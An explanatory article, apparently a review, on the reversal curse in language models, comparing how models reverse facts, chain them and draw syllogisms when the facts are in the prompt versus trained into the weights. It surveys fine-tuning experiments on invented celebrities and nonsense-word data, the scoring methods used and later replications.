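# Reversals and logical inferences from facts in the prompt and from facts trained into a language model's weights

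## Two places a model can hold a fact, and how the difference is tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. When it answers a question, the fact it needs can come from the prompt or from the network's weights, which were set during training. These two sources do not support the same inferences. A model can usually answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if its prompt contains the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", but it often cannot if the sentence appeared only in its training data, even when it can answer "Who did Plato teach?". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this failure in models trained on invented facts and gave it its name. Later experiments found similar gaps for syllogisms and for questions that require combining two facts.

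The gap matters to anyone who trains a model on documents and expects it to give answers that the documents only imply. It is also evidence about how these networks store what they learn, which nobody can read directly from their internals.

### Tokens, weights and prompts

A language model reads and produces text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks in which the computation at each token's position draws on other positions through a mechanism called attention. In the standard kind, the computation can draw only on earlier positions. How the network processes tokens depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions of them. The prompt, or context, is the text the model receives as input when it produces an answer.

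Training sets the weights. The usual objective is next-token prediction: at each position in a text the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training shifts the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps,

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

where the bar means "given". If each word of "Plato taught Aristotle" is one token, training on the sentence raises the probability of "taught" after "Plato" and of "Aristotle" after "Plato taught". At no point does the network have to produce "Plato" from "Aristotle". The reverse question, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, observe, asks for a different conditional probability from the one that training reinforced. That remark alone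 does not settle why the failure occurs, since networks generalise in plenty of ways that no single training sentence spells out.

Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of texts. Both change the model's weights, but a prompt does not. A fact is in context if the prompt states it, and in weights if the model learned it in training and has to recall it without seeing it in the prompt.

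A model has far more room per token for its prompt than for its training text. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training documents and compares the context to working memory. By Patel's rough estimate, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of its pretraining text, against some 320 kilobytes of internal state for each token of a prompt. Karpathy's comparison is useful, but it does not explain why the model recalls the fact well when the question starts from Plato and fails when it starts from Aristotle. If the memory were only hazy, the model should have trouble in both directions.

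### Facts and what follows from them

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) represents a fact as a triple (s, r, t), for source, relation and target. In "Plato taught Aristotle", Plato is the source, "taught" the relation and Aristotle the target. The labels stay with the entities, so Aristotle remains the target even in a question that begins with him. Many papers use A for the source and B for the target.

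A reversal asks for the source given the target: "Who taught Aristotle?"

In a syllogism, a conclusion follows from two statements that share a term and use "all", "some" or "no". *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses syllogisms built from nonsense words. For example, from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp.

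A two-hop question needs two facts joined by an entity that the question does not name. Given "Plato taught Aristotle" and "Aristotle taught Alexander", a model should be able to answer "Whom did Plato's pupil teach?" Aristotle is the bridge entity. "Who taught Alexander's teacher?" needs the same two facts but uses both in reverse, from target to source, so a wrong answer could mean that the model failed to chain the facts or that it failed to reverse them. A test of chaining alone uses both facts in the direction the model learned them.

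### Reversing the order and inverting the relation

Papers often describe a reversal as the step from "A is B" to "B is A", a shorthand that Jeon and colleagues warn can mislead. In their fuller version, a model is trained on A R B and tested on B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is whatever relation makes the reversed sentence true. For example, "Michael is the father of John" becomes "John is the son of Michael", and "Femp are more dangerous than glon" becomes "Glon are less dangerous than femp". Only a symmetric relation, such as "is a friend of", keeps the same wording.

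Some sentences can't be validly reversed by swapping their terms. "All eagles are birds" does not imply "All birds are eagles", so a model that inferred the second from the first would be making a logical error. With "Daphne is a director", the problem is that the question "Who is a director?" has thousands of right answers, so a model that does not name Daphne has made no mistake. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing each description to fit only one person.

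Turning a sentence round can thus change its order, its relation word, or both. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separate the two changes. Suppose that a model has learned "A is the father of B", where B is a son:

| | Question gives A, answer is B | Question gives B, answer is A |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation word | "A is the father of whom?" | "Who is the father of B?" |
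| Inverse relation word | "Who is the son of A?" | "B is the son of whom?" |

Both questions in the right-hand column give B and ask for A, which reverses the order of training. "Who is the son of A?" keeps that order, since A still comes first and the model must produce B, although the model also has to know that "son" is the inverse of "father". In the small models that Zhu and colleagues trained, accuracy depended far more on the column than on the row, so the obstacle for those models was the order of the names, not the meaning of the kinship words.

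The Plato example belongs to the top row. "Who did Plato teach?" and "Who taught Aristotle?" use the same verb, so a model that gets only the first one right cannot have failed because it didn't know that "pupil" is the inverse of "teacher".

### The four-condition test

A model can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" wrongly for many reasons. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that rules out most of them. The title borrows a term from experiments in which rats learned where food was in a maze before they were hungry enough to want it. In the design, researchers train a model on "Plato taught Aristotle", then ask it a forward question and a reverse question, each with and without that fact in the prompt.

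| Condition | What the model receives | Right answer | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, fact in context | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach?" | Aristotle | The model can handle the question |
| Forward, no context | "Who did Plato teach?" | Aristotle | The weights hold the fact |
| Reverse, fact in context | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle?" | Plato | The model can make the inference |
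| Reverse, no context | "Who taught Aristotle?" | Plato | The fact in weights supports the inference |

In their notation, x is the sentence, x′ is an empty context, t is the forward question, t′ is the reverse question, and f(x, t) is the answer to the forward question. They predict that a model will succeed on (x, t), (x′, t) and (x, t′) but fail on (x′, t′). Their experiments with small transformers then showed this pattern.

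A model that fails only in the last condition learned the fact in training, because it answers the forward question from memory. It can also understand the reverse question and turn the relation round, because it does both when the sentence is in the prompt. The failure must therefore come from how training stored the fact or how the model retrieves it to answer a question. If the model had also failed in the second condition, the simple explanation would be that it never learned the fact.

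The third condition matters because small models can fail it. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, prompts of the form "A is the father of B. B is the son of" and had it fill in the final name. It got 6% right for inverse relations and 8% for symmetric ones. Much further training on such material raised both figures to about 99%. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) also treats reversal within the prompt as a difficulty for GPT-2, using contexts such as "The son of Michael is John" followed by "The father of John is". If such a model also fails without the context, that failure is not evidence about its weights, since the model could not make the inference even with the context. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues gave their transformers practice at reversal within a context. In one reversal data set, 12.5% of the training sequences show a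 relation in both directions within one context.

A larger model can pass the third condition by elimination alone. If the prompt is a single sentence with two names and the question uses one, the other is the answer. Zhu and colleagues concede that some of their prompts may allow this kind of shallow matching. Filling the prompt with many facts prevents it, because more than one name then remains.

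The context–weights gap is the difference between the third and fourth conditions, calculated as accuracy on an inference with the facts in context minus accuracy on the same inference with the facts in weights. A model that scores 95% in context and 5% from weights has a gap of 90 percentage points. If the same model answers only half of the forward questions correctly from memory (the second condition), part of that gap may come from facts it never learned properly rather than from reversal.

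### Why researchers invent the facts

The Plato and Aristotle example is useful as an illustration, but it would make a poor test item because pretraining text contains sentences that put the pupil first, such as "Aristotle studied under Plato". A right answer in the fourth condition may come from one of these sentences rather than from a reversal. Researchers seldom know exactly what a commercial model's training set contains, so they cannot rule this out for any famous fact, nor can they be sure that an obscure fact appears in neither direction.

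Testing with invented facts keeps a model from relying on answers it learned in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and then controlled the order in which each name and description appeared. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the content words with nonsense, which also stops a model from using common sense to guess, for example, that a wolf is more dangerous than a rabbit. They tested the model before fine-tuning, and it scored near chance on the simple reversals and syllogisms, as expected if neither pretraining nor common sense supplies the answers.

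A model might do badly with invented words simply because odd strings of letters may split into awkward tokens. For their largest data set, Lampinen and colleagues made words of four or five letters from plausible English sounds and confirmed that models could reason about them in context, so the vocabulary was not the main obstacle. Berglund and colleagues caution that a model may generalise differently from synthetic facts like theirs than from ordinary pretraining text.

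### Three ways to score an answer

The simplest measure is exact match, which counts the model's written answer as correct only if it matches the expected string. This is close to what a user would notice. But it can mark a correct long answer wrong, because a description has many acceptable wordings and a name has only one. Forward and reverse questions may therefore differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to memory. Exact match also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a completely wrong answer.

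A likelihood comparison can detect an association too faint to show up in a model's written answer. Berglund and colleagues prompted a model with a description and compared the probability it gave to the right name with the probability it gave to a random wrong name from the same data. They averaged the log probabilities over ten wordings of each prompt, then compared the two sets of values across thirty people, because a single pair proves little when some names are more common than others. A wrong answer alone does not prove that training left no trace of the reverse fact, because a language model learns to predict what people would write.

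The third method is choice among options. The experimenter computes the probability of several complete answers and counts the model as correct if the true answer is the most probable; the model need not see the options. For the invented celebrities, Lampinen and colleagues scored the right name against three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Guessing gives 50% when the only choice is between "more" and "less", and about 1.6% with the 64 options that *Latent learning* uses for some of its questions. A score of 30% is therefore close to chance with four options but far above it with 64. The choice of wrong options matters as much as their number, because a model that doesn't know the fact can still reject an option that fits the sentence poorly. In their largest data set, Lampinen and colleagues therefore used wrong options that were true of some other entity.

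These scores can differ widely for the same model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fine-tuning has taught a model thirty facts of the form "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", always with the name first. Asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, it gives a probability of 0.30 to some other celebrity, 0.02 to Uriah Hawthorne and 0.001 to each of three names drawn at random. The other twenty-nine questions come out the same way. Exact match is then 0%, and the model appears unable to recall any of the facts in reverse. But the right name is twenty times as likely as each random one, so the model scores 100% when choosing among those four names. If the favoured wrong name is added to the options, that score falls to 0%. By the likelihood test of Berglund and colleagues, which checks whether the right name is any likelier than a random one, this model has partly escaped the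 reversal curse, even though it answers all thirty questions wrongly.

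## Reversal tests after fine-tuning on invented facts

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two model families, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Meta's Llama-1, on sentences about celebrities they had invented. Several later studies train models on the same sentences.

### Ninety invented people

The training set describes ninety people in three groups of thirty. Every sentence about the name-first group puts the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The description-first group always has the reverse order, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The both-order group is described in both orders, but each document uses only one. Each fact has thirty wordings per order, for a total of 3,600 documents of one short sentence each.

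After fine-tuning, Berglund and colleagues prompted the models with ten new wordings for every fact in the name-first and description-first groups and counted exact matches. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows:

| Group | Question in the trained order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Exact match is a strict measure for descriptions, so the 50.0% may understate how many facts the model recalled. The reverse question for the description-first group also asks for a description, so the bottom row might exclude some reasonable answers. This problem doesn't affect the reverse score in the top row, where the answer is only a name. The model recalled at least half of that row's facts in the trained order but gave no correct names in reverse. Picking at random among thirty names would have scored 3.3%.

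In the likelihood comparison for the name-first group, Berglund and colleagues also found no significant difference between the right name and a random one in any of twelve fine-tuning runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In one run of the largest model, the right name had an average log probability of −10.47, or about 1 in 35,000, compared with −10.28 for a random name.

In eleven of the twelve runs, the random name was slightly more likely than the correct one, possibly because of how the random names were chosen. They came from the fine-tuning set, where sixty of the ninety people have names that follow a description. If some of the random names belonged to those sixty, fine-tuning had already made them more likely after any description, which could mask a small gain for the correct name. A gain large enough to produce correct answers would still have raised the exact-match scores.

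### Changes that did not help

A score of zero may just be the result of poor training settings. Berglund and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, under twenty combinations of learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size (how many documents each step uses), and Llama-1, with 7 billion weights, under twelve. Accuracy in the reverse direction stayed near zero in every combination.

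The both-order group was included to help models learn to reverse facts. Half of the documents concern these thirty people, and together they show that a fact stated in one order also appears in the other. A model could have applied this pattern to the remaining sixty people, but none did. The paraphrases were also meant to help, because earlier work by the same researchers had found that rewording a fact many times helps a model use it. Every paraphrase kept the order of the original sentence, and the reverse score stayed at zero.

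More data did not change the result. With 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each, the training set grew to 40,000 documents. The smallest GPT-3 model answered 99.9% of the description-first questions in the trained order and none in reverse. This run is weak evidence for the name-first group, because accuracy in the trained order fell to 9.8%. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the more varied phrasing made exact matches rarer. The experiment was also limited to one run of one small model.

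They also tried prompt tuning, which learns a string of input vectors to place in front of the prompt without changing the model's weights. They tuned a prompt for the 7-billion-weight Llama-1 on thirty wordings of one fact about Daphne Barrington. The model then predicted her description well from her name, but it predicted her name as badly from her own description as from descriptions of other people. A model can't learn from a single fact that facts are reversible, so this run shows only that the failure also occurs when the weights don't change.

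All of these variations kept next-token prediction as the objective and presented each tested fact in only one order. They rule out poor settings and too few paraphrases as explanations, but a different objective or a different kind of training data might still work.

### Instructions in reverse order

In their Experiment 3, Berglund and colleagues replaced descriptions of people with instructions for answering questions. One item pairs a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". In one data set each instruction puts the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>"), and in the other it puts the answer first ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). Each set has 1,100 pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also includes the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. The model is tested on the other 100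 pairs, for which it has seen only the instruction.

Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights scored above 80% after training on question-first instructions and below 7% after training on answer-first ones. Over twenty passes through the answer-first data, accuracy varied between 0 and 7% without an upward trend. The few correct answers probably don't reflect memory of the right pairings. The trained answers are related in topic to the questions, so a model can sometimes be right by giving any plausible answer it saw in training.

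This is a harder test of the idea that models need to see reversals to learn them. The answer-first training set contains a thousand examples of the step the model has to make, from an answer-first instruction to a question-first exchange, whereas only thirty people appear in both orders in the celebrity data. The models still did not extend the step to the remaining hundred cases. The failure is also not confined to sentences built on "is".

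### The control with the fact in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues checked that GPT-3 can handle a reversed question at all by stating each fact in the prompt in one order and asking for it in the other. Models of every size scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67% (one miss in thirty) on description-first facts.

This prompt gives the model more help than the fine-tuning test does. It opens with three solved examples of the same reversal, which show the task and the form of the answer. The fact the model needs comes right before the question, and the prompt supplies the start of the answer, such as "The person you are asking for is". The fine-tuned models got only a question or the opening of a sentence, with no solved examples, and had to find one fact among facts about ninety people.

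The control shows that GPT-3 can handle the relation and the wording of the question. But the difference between 100% in context and 0% from weights does not fairly measure the effect of where the fact is stored, because the two tests also differ in other ways. A data-matched comparison would put the entire training set into the prompt.

### Recognising an answer the model cannot recall

The tests described so far all required the model to produce the missing name or description. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (NeurIPS 2024), Lin, Fu and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families, on the name-first and description-first sentences of Berglund and colleagues, leaving out the both-order group.

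For open questions, Lin and colleagues scored the share of the right answer's words that appear in the response. This is more forgiving than exact match, and a wrong description can earn a few points through words it happens to share with the right one. The multiple-choice questions print four options, all from the same group of people, so guessing gives 25%. The ranges below cover the six models:

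| Trained order | Question gives | Open question | Four options in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse. When asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", one fine-tuned Llama 2 model named Cora Bellingham, another of the invented people, instead of Daphne Barrington. But the same model chose Barrington when the prompt listed her among four names. Across the six models, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers to these reversed multiple-choice questions were correct for name-first facts. Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is more likely a failure of backward recall than a failure to understand that the name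 and the description refer to the same person.

However, a multiple-choice question lists the names, so the model can answer by recalling the description that goes with each name and comparing it with the one in the question. This uses the facts only in their trained order, from name to description. Success therefore shows that the model can use a name-first fact to answer a question asking for the name if the prompt includes that name, but not that training stored a link from the description to the name. This interpretation also fits the null result of the likelihood comparison, where the prompt contained a description but no names.

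### The bias towards names

The description-first rows are stranger, because a model that answers around 90% of open questions such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies" drops to chance when the same questions come with four options, including the right answer. If it chose the name that appeared most often with the description, it would do as well on these multiple-choice questions as on those about name-first facts, since both groups pair names with descriptions equally often.

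Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "thinking bias". On their account, a model asked about a person starts its recall from the names in the prompt. This works after name-first training, because the names lead to the descriptions. After description-first training, the names don't lead to the descriptions, so the model guesses, even though starting from the description would have given it the answer.

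Their evidence comes partly from chain of thought. They told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, and counted how often that fact had a name as its subject. For facts the models had seen only with the description first, the share was still between 70.5% and 99.1%. Chat models without the fine-tuning behaved similarly on questions about real celebrities.

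They also measured a saliency score in two Llama 2 models, which combines how strongly one position attends to another with how much that attention affects the model's error. In the middle and later layers, names contributed more to the choice than descriptions did. This held even when the question contained one name and the four options were all descriptions. That case is stronger evidence, because a model choosing between four names has to attend to names anyway. However, the score averages over all the tokens of a name or description, which may lower it for long descriptions full of minor words.

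The facts a model writes before answering are weaker evidence of where its recall began than they seem. In one example, a model justified its choice by writing that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies". Training had never linked the two, so the model had not recalled this but had joined the description in the question to one of the listed names. For facts trained with the name first, starting from a name should help recall. But when the question gave the description, writing a fact first lowered accuracy in all four models, for instance from 70.3% to 48.9% in the larger Llama 2 model. This is probably because a sentence that begins with a name commits the model to one of the four candidates before it has compared them. The subject of the written sentence may therefore reflect a choice the model had already made rather than where recall began.

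Several further tests by Lin and colleagues show how far the pattern extends:

- Names as long as the descriptions, at about twenty tokens each, left it in place. In two Llama 2 models, multiple-choice accuracy was 51.7–61.0% for name-first facts and 23.0–28.2% for description-first ones, so the shortness of names is not the cause.
- Invented novels gave the same split. Models could choose the right option only if training had put the title before the plot, so the bias is not specific to people.
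- Longer training did not remove it. After twenty passes through the description-first data instead of three, multiple-choice accuracy was still near chance.
- Training on solved multiple-choice questions about additional invented people improved accuracy for those people and left the original ones near chance.

Lin and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pretraining text. In a sample of English Wikipedia, 76.9% of the sentences that mention a person by name have a name in the subject, not counting sentences with "he" or "she" as the subject. This fits their explanation but does not test it. They say a test would require full access to a model's pretraining data, or training a model from scratch on text with a different proportion of such sentences.

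A bias towards names could not explain the reversal curse by itself. That explanation already assumes the curse, because it assumes that a model trained on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" cannot recall the symphony when given Hawthorne's name. The bias would explain why this one-way recall hurts performance more on some multiple-choice questions than on others.

### Replications on later models

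The models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and are far less capable than those of 2026, but the basic failure persists, at least in small models. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025, on the same celebrity data with ordinary next-token training, and its accuracy in reverse stayed near 0%. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a near-zero success rate for a pretrained model with a billion weights fine-tuned only on forward facts. The same model reached 50% with a different recipe for the training data. The failure therefore depends on what the fine-tuning data contains, although Berglund and colleagues could not prevent it by including examples in both orders.

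The split between recall and recognition also appears in much larger models, although the evidence does not come from fine-tuning. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a question direct if its answer came second in the source text and reverse if its answer came first. To separate recall from storage, they considered only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original passage up to the answer.

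On these facts, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions correctly without intermediate reasoning. Twelve of the thirteen models did worse on reverse questions. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. The same caveat applies as for Lin and colleagues, because a model that sees the candidate answers can check each one in the forward direction. The nine-point gap is also not comparable with the near-total failure after fine-tuning, because pretraining text may well state many of these facts in both orders.

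### Whether a model would say what it has inferred

A language model learns to predict what people write, so it could have inferred that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington and still give another answer. Berglund and colleagues raise this objection and accept that their test cannot directly show whether a model has made the deduction.

Their reply is that the model fails even as a predictor of text. People who write "A is B" often write "B is A" elsewhere, sometimes in the same document. Suppose that D is the distribution of the training text, and that "n is d" appears in it for some name n and description d. Berglund and colleagues then claim that

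P_D("d is n") > P_D("d′ is n′"),

where n′ and d′ are a name and a description that both occur in the text but that someone has paired at random. In words, once a fact has appeared in one order, it is a better bet than a random pairing to appear in the other. A model that had learned this regularity would make "Daphne Barrington" likelier after her description, whether or not it had any notion of logical consequence. Berglund and colleagues call its absence a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the models did not learn from their training text how facts in such text generalise.

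Given this reply, the experiment only has to show that the model's predictions miss a pattern common in human writing, not that the model has failed to deduce something. The reply also makes the likelihood comparison more important than the wrong answers. A tendency to avoid stating the name might explain a wrong answer, but it would not so easily explain why the model gives the right name no higher likelihood than a random one.

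Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the introduction to *LLMs trained on A is B fail to learn B is A* on a discussion forum, where a reader argued that the failure counts against the view that language models simply simulate the people who wrote their training text. A simulated person who knew the fact would find the reverse question trivial. One of the paper's authors agreed with the reader.

### From a few added facts to pretraining

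Berglund and colleagues chose fine-tuning over pretraining because of the cost. Each of their invented sentences stands alone, whereas a real document about Valentina Tereshkova may call her the first woman in space in one sentence and begin the next with "As the first woman in space", which gives the fact in both orders. The experiments show what happens to a fact that appears in only one order, but they can't show how many facts in pretraining text appear that way. In the forum discussion, one of the authors expected the reversal curse to matter little in practice, because training text gives many facts in both directions. The team's test on real celebrities found an asymmetry, but they could treat it only as tentative evidence because they lacked access to the training data.

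For evidence about pretraining, Berglund and colleagues cite Roger Grosse and others, who used influence functions to estimate how much a given training example changes a model's output. In models of up to 52 billion weights, examples that matched the order of the question had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. This evidence comes from realistic training, but it relies on a series of approximations, and the models are private.

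Experiments with small fine-tuning sets are also weak evidence about whether next-token prediction must produce one-way memories. Descriptions of thirty people in both orders, or a thousand instructions, may be too few to change how an already trained network stores facts. A network trained on a relation in both directions from the start might store it differently. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, report that language models trained from scratch on artificial networks of relations can infer reverse facts they have never seen. If so, the zeros in the fine-tuning experiments reflect both the training objective and how pretraining had already shaped the models, and experiments that start from a pretrained model cannot separate the two.

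## The same facts given in the prompt or trained in

In their in-context control, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 only the one fact it needed, which was an easier task than the fine-tuned models faced. Lampinen and colleagues removed this mismatch by using the same texts in both conditions. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of texts, put the same texts into the prompt of a copy without the fine-tuning, and asked both the same questions.

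### One set of texts, used twice

Lampinen and colleagues tested facts in context by joining the documents of a training set into one long prompt and telling the model to use them in answering. For the largest data sets, they included only a random eighth of the documents, because the documents repeat some facts and longer prompts caused interference, which made the model use the text less well. The prompted model therefore had less text to work from than the fine-tuned one in those cases.

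To test facts trained into the weights, the researchers fine-tuned the model for 200 to 1,000 steps of 8 or 16 examples each, so it processed 1,600 to 16,000 examples, counting repetitions.

They scored both versions by having the model choose among options that were not listed in the question. The fine-tuned model therefore had to predict the start of the name from the description alone, whereas in Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions a model could work back from a listed name. The paper shows its main results in charts and describes the differences in words, with few exact values.

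### Celebrities and the names a model has learned to produce

The first data set is the 3,600 celebrity sentences of Berglund and colleagues. The training sentences always give the name before the description, and the questions give the description and ask for the name. With all the sentences in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered nearly every question correctly. This is stronger evidence than the one-fact control, because the model cannot find the answer by elimination when the prompt contains dozens of names. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, the model scored near zero. Without fine-tuning or the sentences in the prompt, it scored near chance, which is 25% with four options.

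Fine-tuning thus made the model do worse than guessing. Not knowing the reverse facts would not explain this. According to Lampinen and colleagues, the fine-tuned model always gave a higher probability to names that had followed descriptions in the training sentences, whatever description it was given. The same imbalance may have affected the likelihood comparison of Berglund and colleagues.

This habit can push the score far below chance. Suppose the options come from a pool of sixty names, thirty of which appeared after descriptions in training, and the experimenter draws three wrong options at random. In about 89% of questions, at least one wrong option is one of these thirty favoured names, and the model answers all of those questions wrongly. It guesses on the remaining 11%, so it scores about 3% overall. A model could have a weak link from each description to the right name and still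 score this badly, because the habit would hide it. The gap between nearly 100% in context and nearly 0% from weights therefore overstates how much the model failed to learn from fine-tuning, since a model that had learned nothing would have scored 25%.

In a later study, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) partly removed the imbalance. They repeated the celebrity experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 120 invented people, and added training examples with prompts for a random name from the set, without a description, so that the model had practice in producing the names. Plain fine-tuning still failed, even with sixteen attempts at each question. Putting the whole training set in the prompt worked best of the methods they compared.

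Lack of practice at writing the names is therefore not the whole explanation. However, the correction added only 120 examples, about one per name, while sixty of the names also followed descriptions in the ordinary training sentences. Sixteen guesses spread evenly over the 120 names would include the right one about one time in eight. Extra attempts brought no improvement, so the model was probably still concentrating its guesses on the wrong names.

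### Comparisons between nonsense things

The second data set has a hundred facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", built from 28 comparison words. Each fact appears in ten training examples with different openings, such as "Did you know that". The test pairs the correct reversal, "glon are less dangerous than femp", with a contradictory one, "glon are more dangerous than femp". The wrong option is the training sentence with the two names swapped, so a model that had learned only which words go together might well favour it.

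The prompted model again did better than the fine-tuned one, but by less than with the celebrities. The gap is smaller partly because a model that guesses between two options gets 50%, so the context can add at most 50 points to its score. The prompted model's accuracy was also lower here, and Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words were the cause. To test this, they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense and left the rest of the data unchanged. Accuracy with the full data set in the prompt fell considerably. They conjecture that a model uses a long prompt less effectively when it has no prior expectations about the words in it.

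Fine-tuning repeats each invented word many times, which may make it familiar to the model, whereas a prompt does not provide that repetition. If so, tests with invented words make the performance gap between facts in the prompt and facts trained into the weights look smaller than it would be with ordinary names.

### A syllogism and its six candidate conclusions

The third data set contains 69 examples, each stating two premises together. One example reads "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test then opens with "The relationships between yomp and troff are:" and compares six possible continuations, which use "all", "some" or "no" in either direction. Random guessing would be right one time in six.

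With real words in place of the nonsense, the premises might be "All mammals are animals" and "All dogs are mammals". It follows that all dogs are animals, or in the original words, that all troff are yomp. A second pair, made up for illustration and not taken from the paper, changes only the second premise, to "All glon are troff". With real words, this pair could be "All penguins are birds" and "All penguins are swimmers". It follows that some birds are swimmers, but not that all are. The table assumes that at least one thing of each kind exists.

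| Candidate | Given "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Given "All glon are yomp. All glon are troff." |
|---|---|---|
| All troff are yomp | Follows (the expected answer) | Does not follow |
| All yomp are troff | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| Some troff are yomp | Follows, but says less | Follows |
| Some yomp are troff | Follows, but says less | Follows |
| No troff are yomp | Contradicts the premises | Contradicts the premises |
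| No yomp are troff | Contradicts the premises | Contradicts the premises |

A model can get the first pair right by word association. Training on "All troff are glon" and "All glon are yomp" teaches the network to associate troff with glon, and it makes "yomp" likely after "All glon are". Some of that likelihood may carry over to "All troff are", making "All troff are yomp" the most likely conclusion without the model using the meaning of "all". In the second pair, troff and glon also occur together and "yomp" also follows "All glon are", so the same association favours "All troff are yomp", which is wrong here.

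Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the premises raised accuracy above chance, and they suggest that this kind of association may explain the improvement. They point out that the shortcut is invalid for most forms of syllogism, such as those with "some" in place of "all". For example, "Some dogs are pets" and "Some pets are cats" do not imply "Some dogs are cats". The model did much better with the premises in the prompt than after fine-tuning, as one would expect if it also took the quantifiers into account.

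A model could beat chance on part of the test with a crude habit, such as always choosing an "all" statement after two "all" premises and guessing the direction. It would be right half the time on items like the first pair and never on items like the second, so its average over a mixed set could exceed one in six. To separate deduction from association, one would have to compare accuracy across forms where the two lead to different answers.

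### Facts inside a connected body of knowledge

The celebrity sentences and nonsense comparisons are isolated facts, but the largest data set is a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, adapted from real ones. Each category has one to six properties of its own and inherits those of the categories above it. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, then spread the facts over 2,200 documents. Most are short Wikipedia-style articles, and some are questions with answers, included so that the model doesn't lose its ability to answer questions.

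They tested four kinds of question. The examples in the table use real words for readability.

| Test | Example | Advantage of context over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A trained fact in new words, in the same direction | Some |
| Reversal | From "Dogs are a type of mammal" to "Mammals include dogs" | Larger |
| Syllogism | From "Dogs are mammals" and "Mammals are warm-blooded" to "Dogs are warm-blooded" | Larger |
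| Category holdout | Training gives only a category's parent, and the test asks for everything that follows | Minimal |

Unlike in the celebrity experiment, fine-tuning alone produced correct reversals more often than chance. Lampinen and colleagues think the surrounding facts helped. Suppose the model must get from "Birds include eagles" to "Eagles are a type of bird". If training also included "Eagles have wings", the model can connect eagles with wings and wings with birds, and favour the right answer without reversing the first sentence. Having wings does not prove that something is a bird, but the model only has to rank the right answer above a few wrong ones.

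Chaudhry and colleagues took up this distinction in their version of the hierarchy, which has 350 categories in 7,140 documents. They call a reversal strict if no other route through the training facts leads to the answer, and non-strict if one does. They also made the test harder by requiring the model to write out every valid answer instead of ranking a few options. On strict reversals, the prompted model did much better than models given only ordinary fine-tuning on the facts, even one that was also trained to reason before answering. The partial success of fine-tuned models in a connected body of knowledge is therefore weak evidence that they can reverse a fact, since they may have reached the answer by another route.

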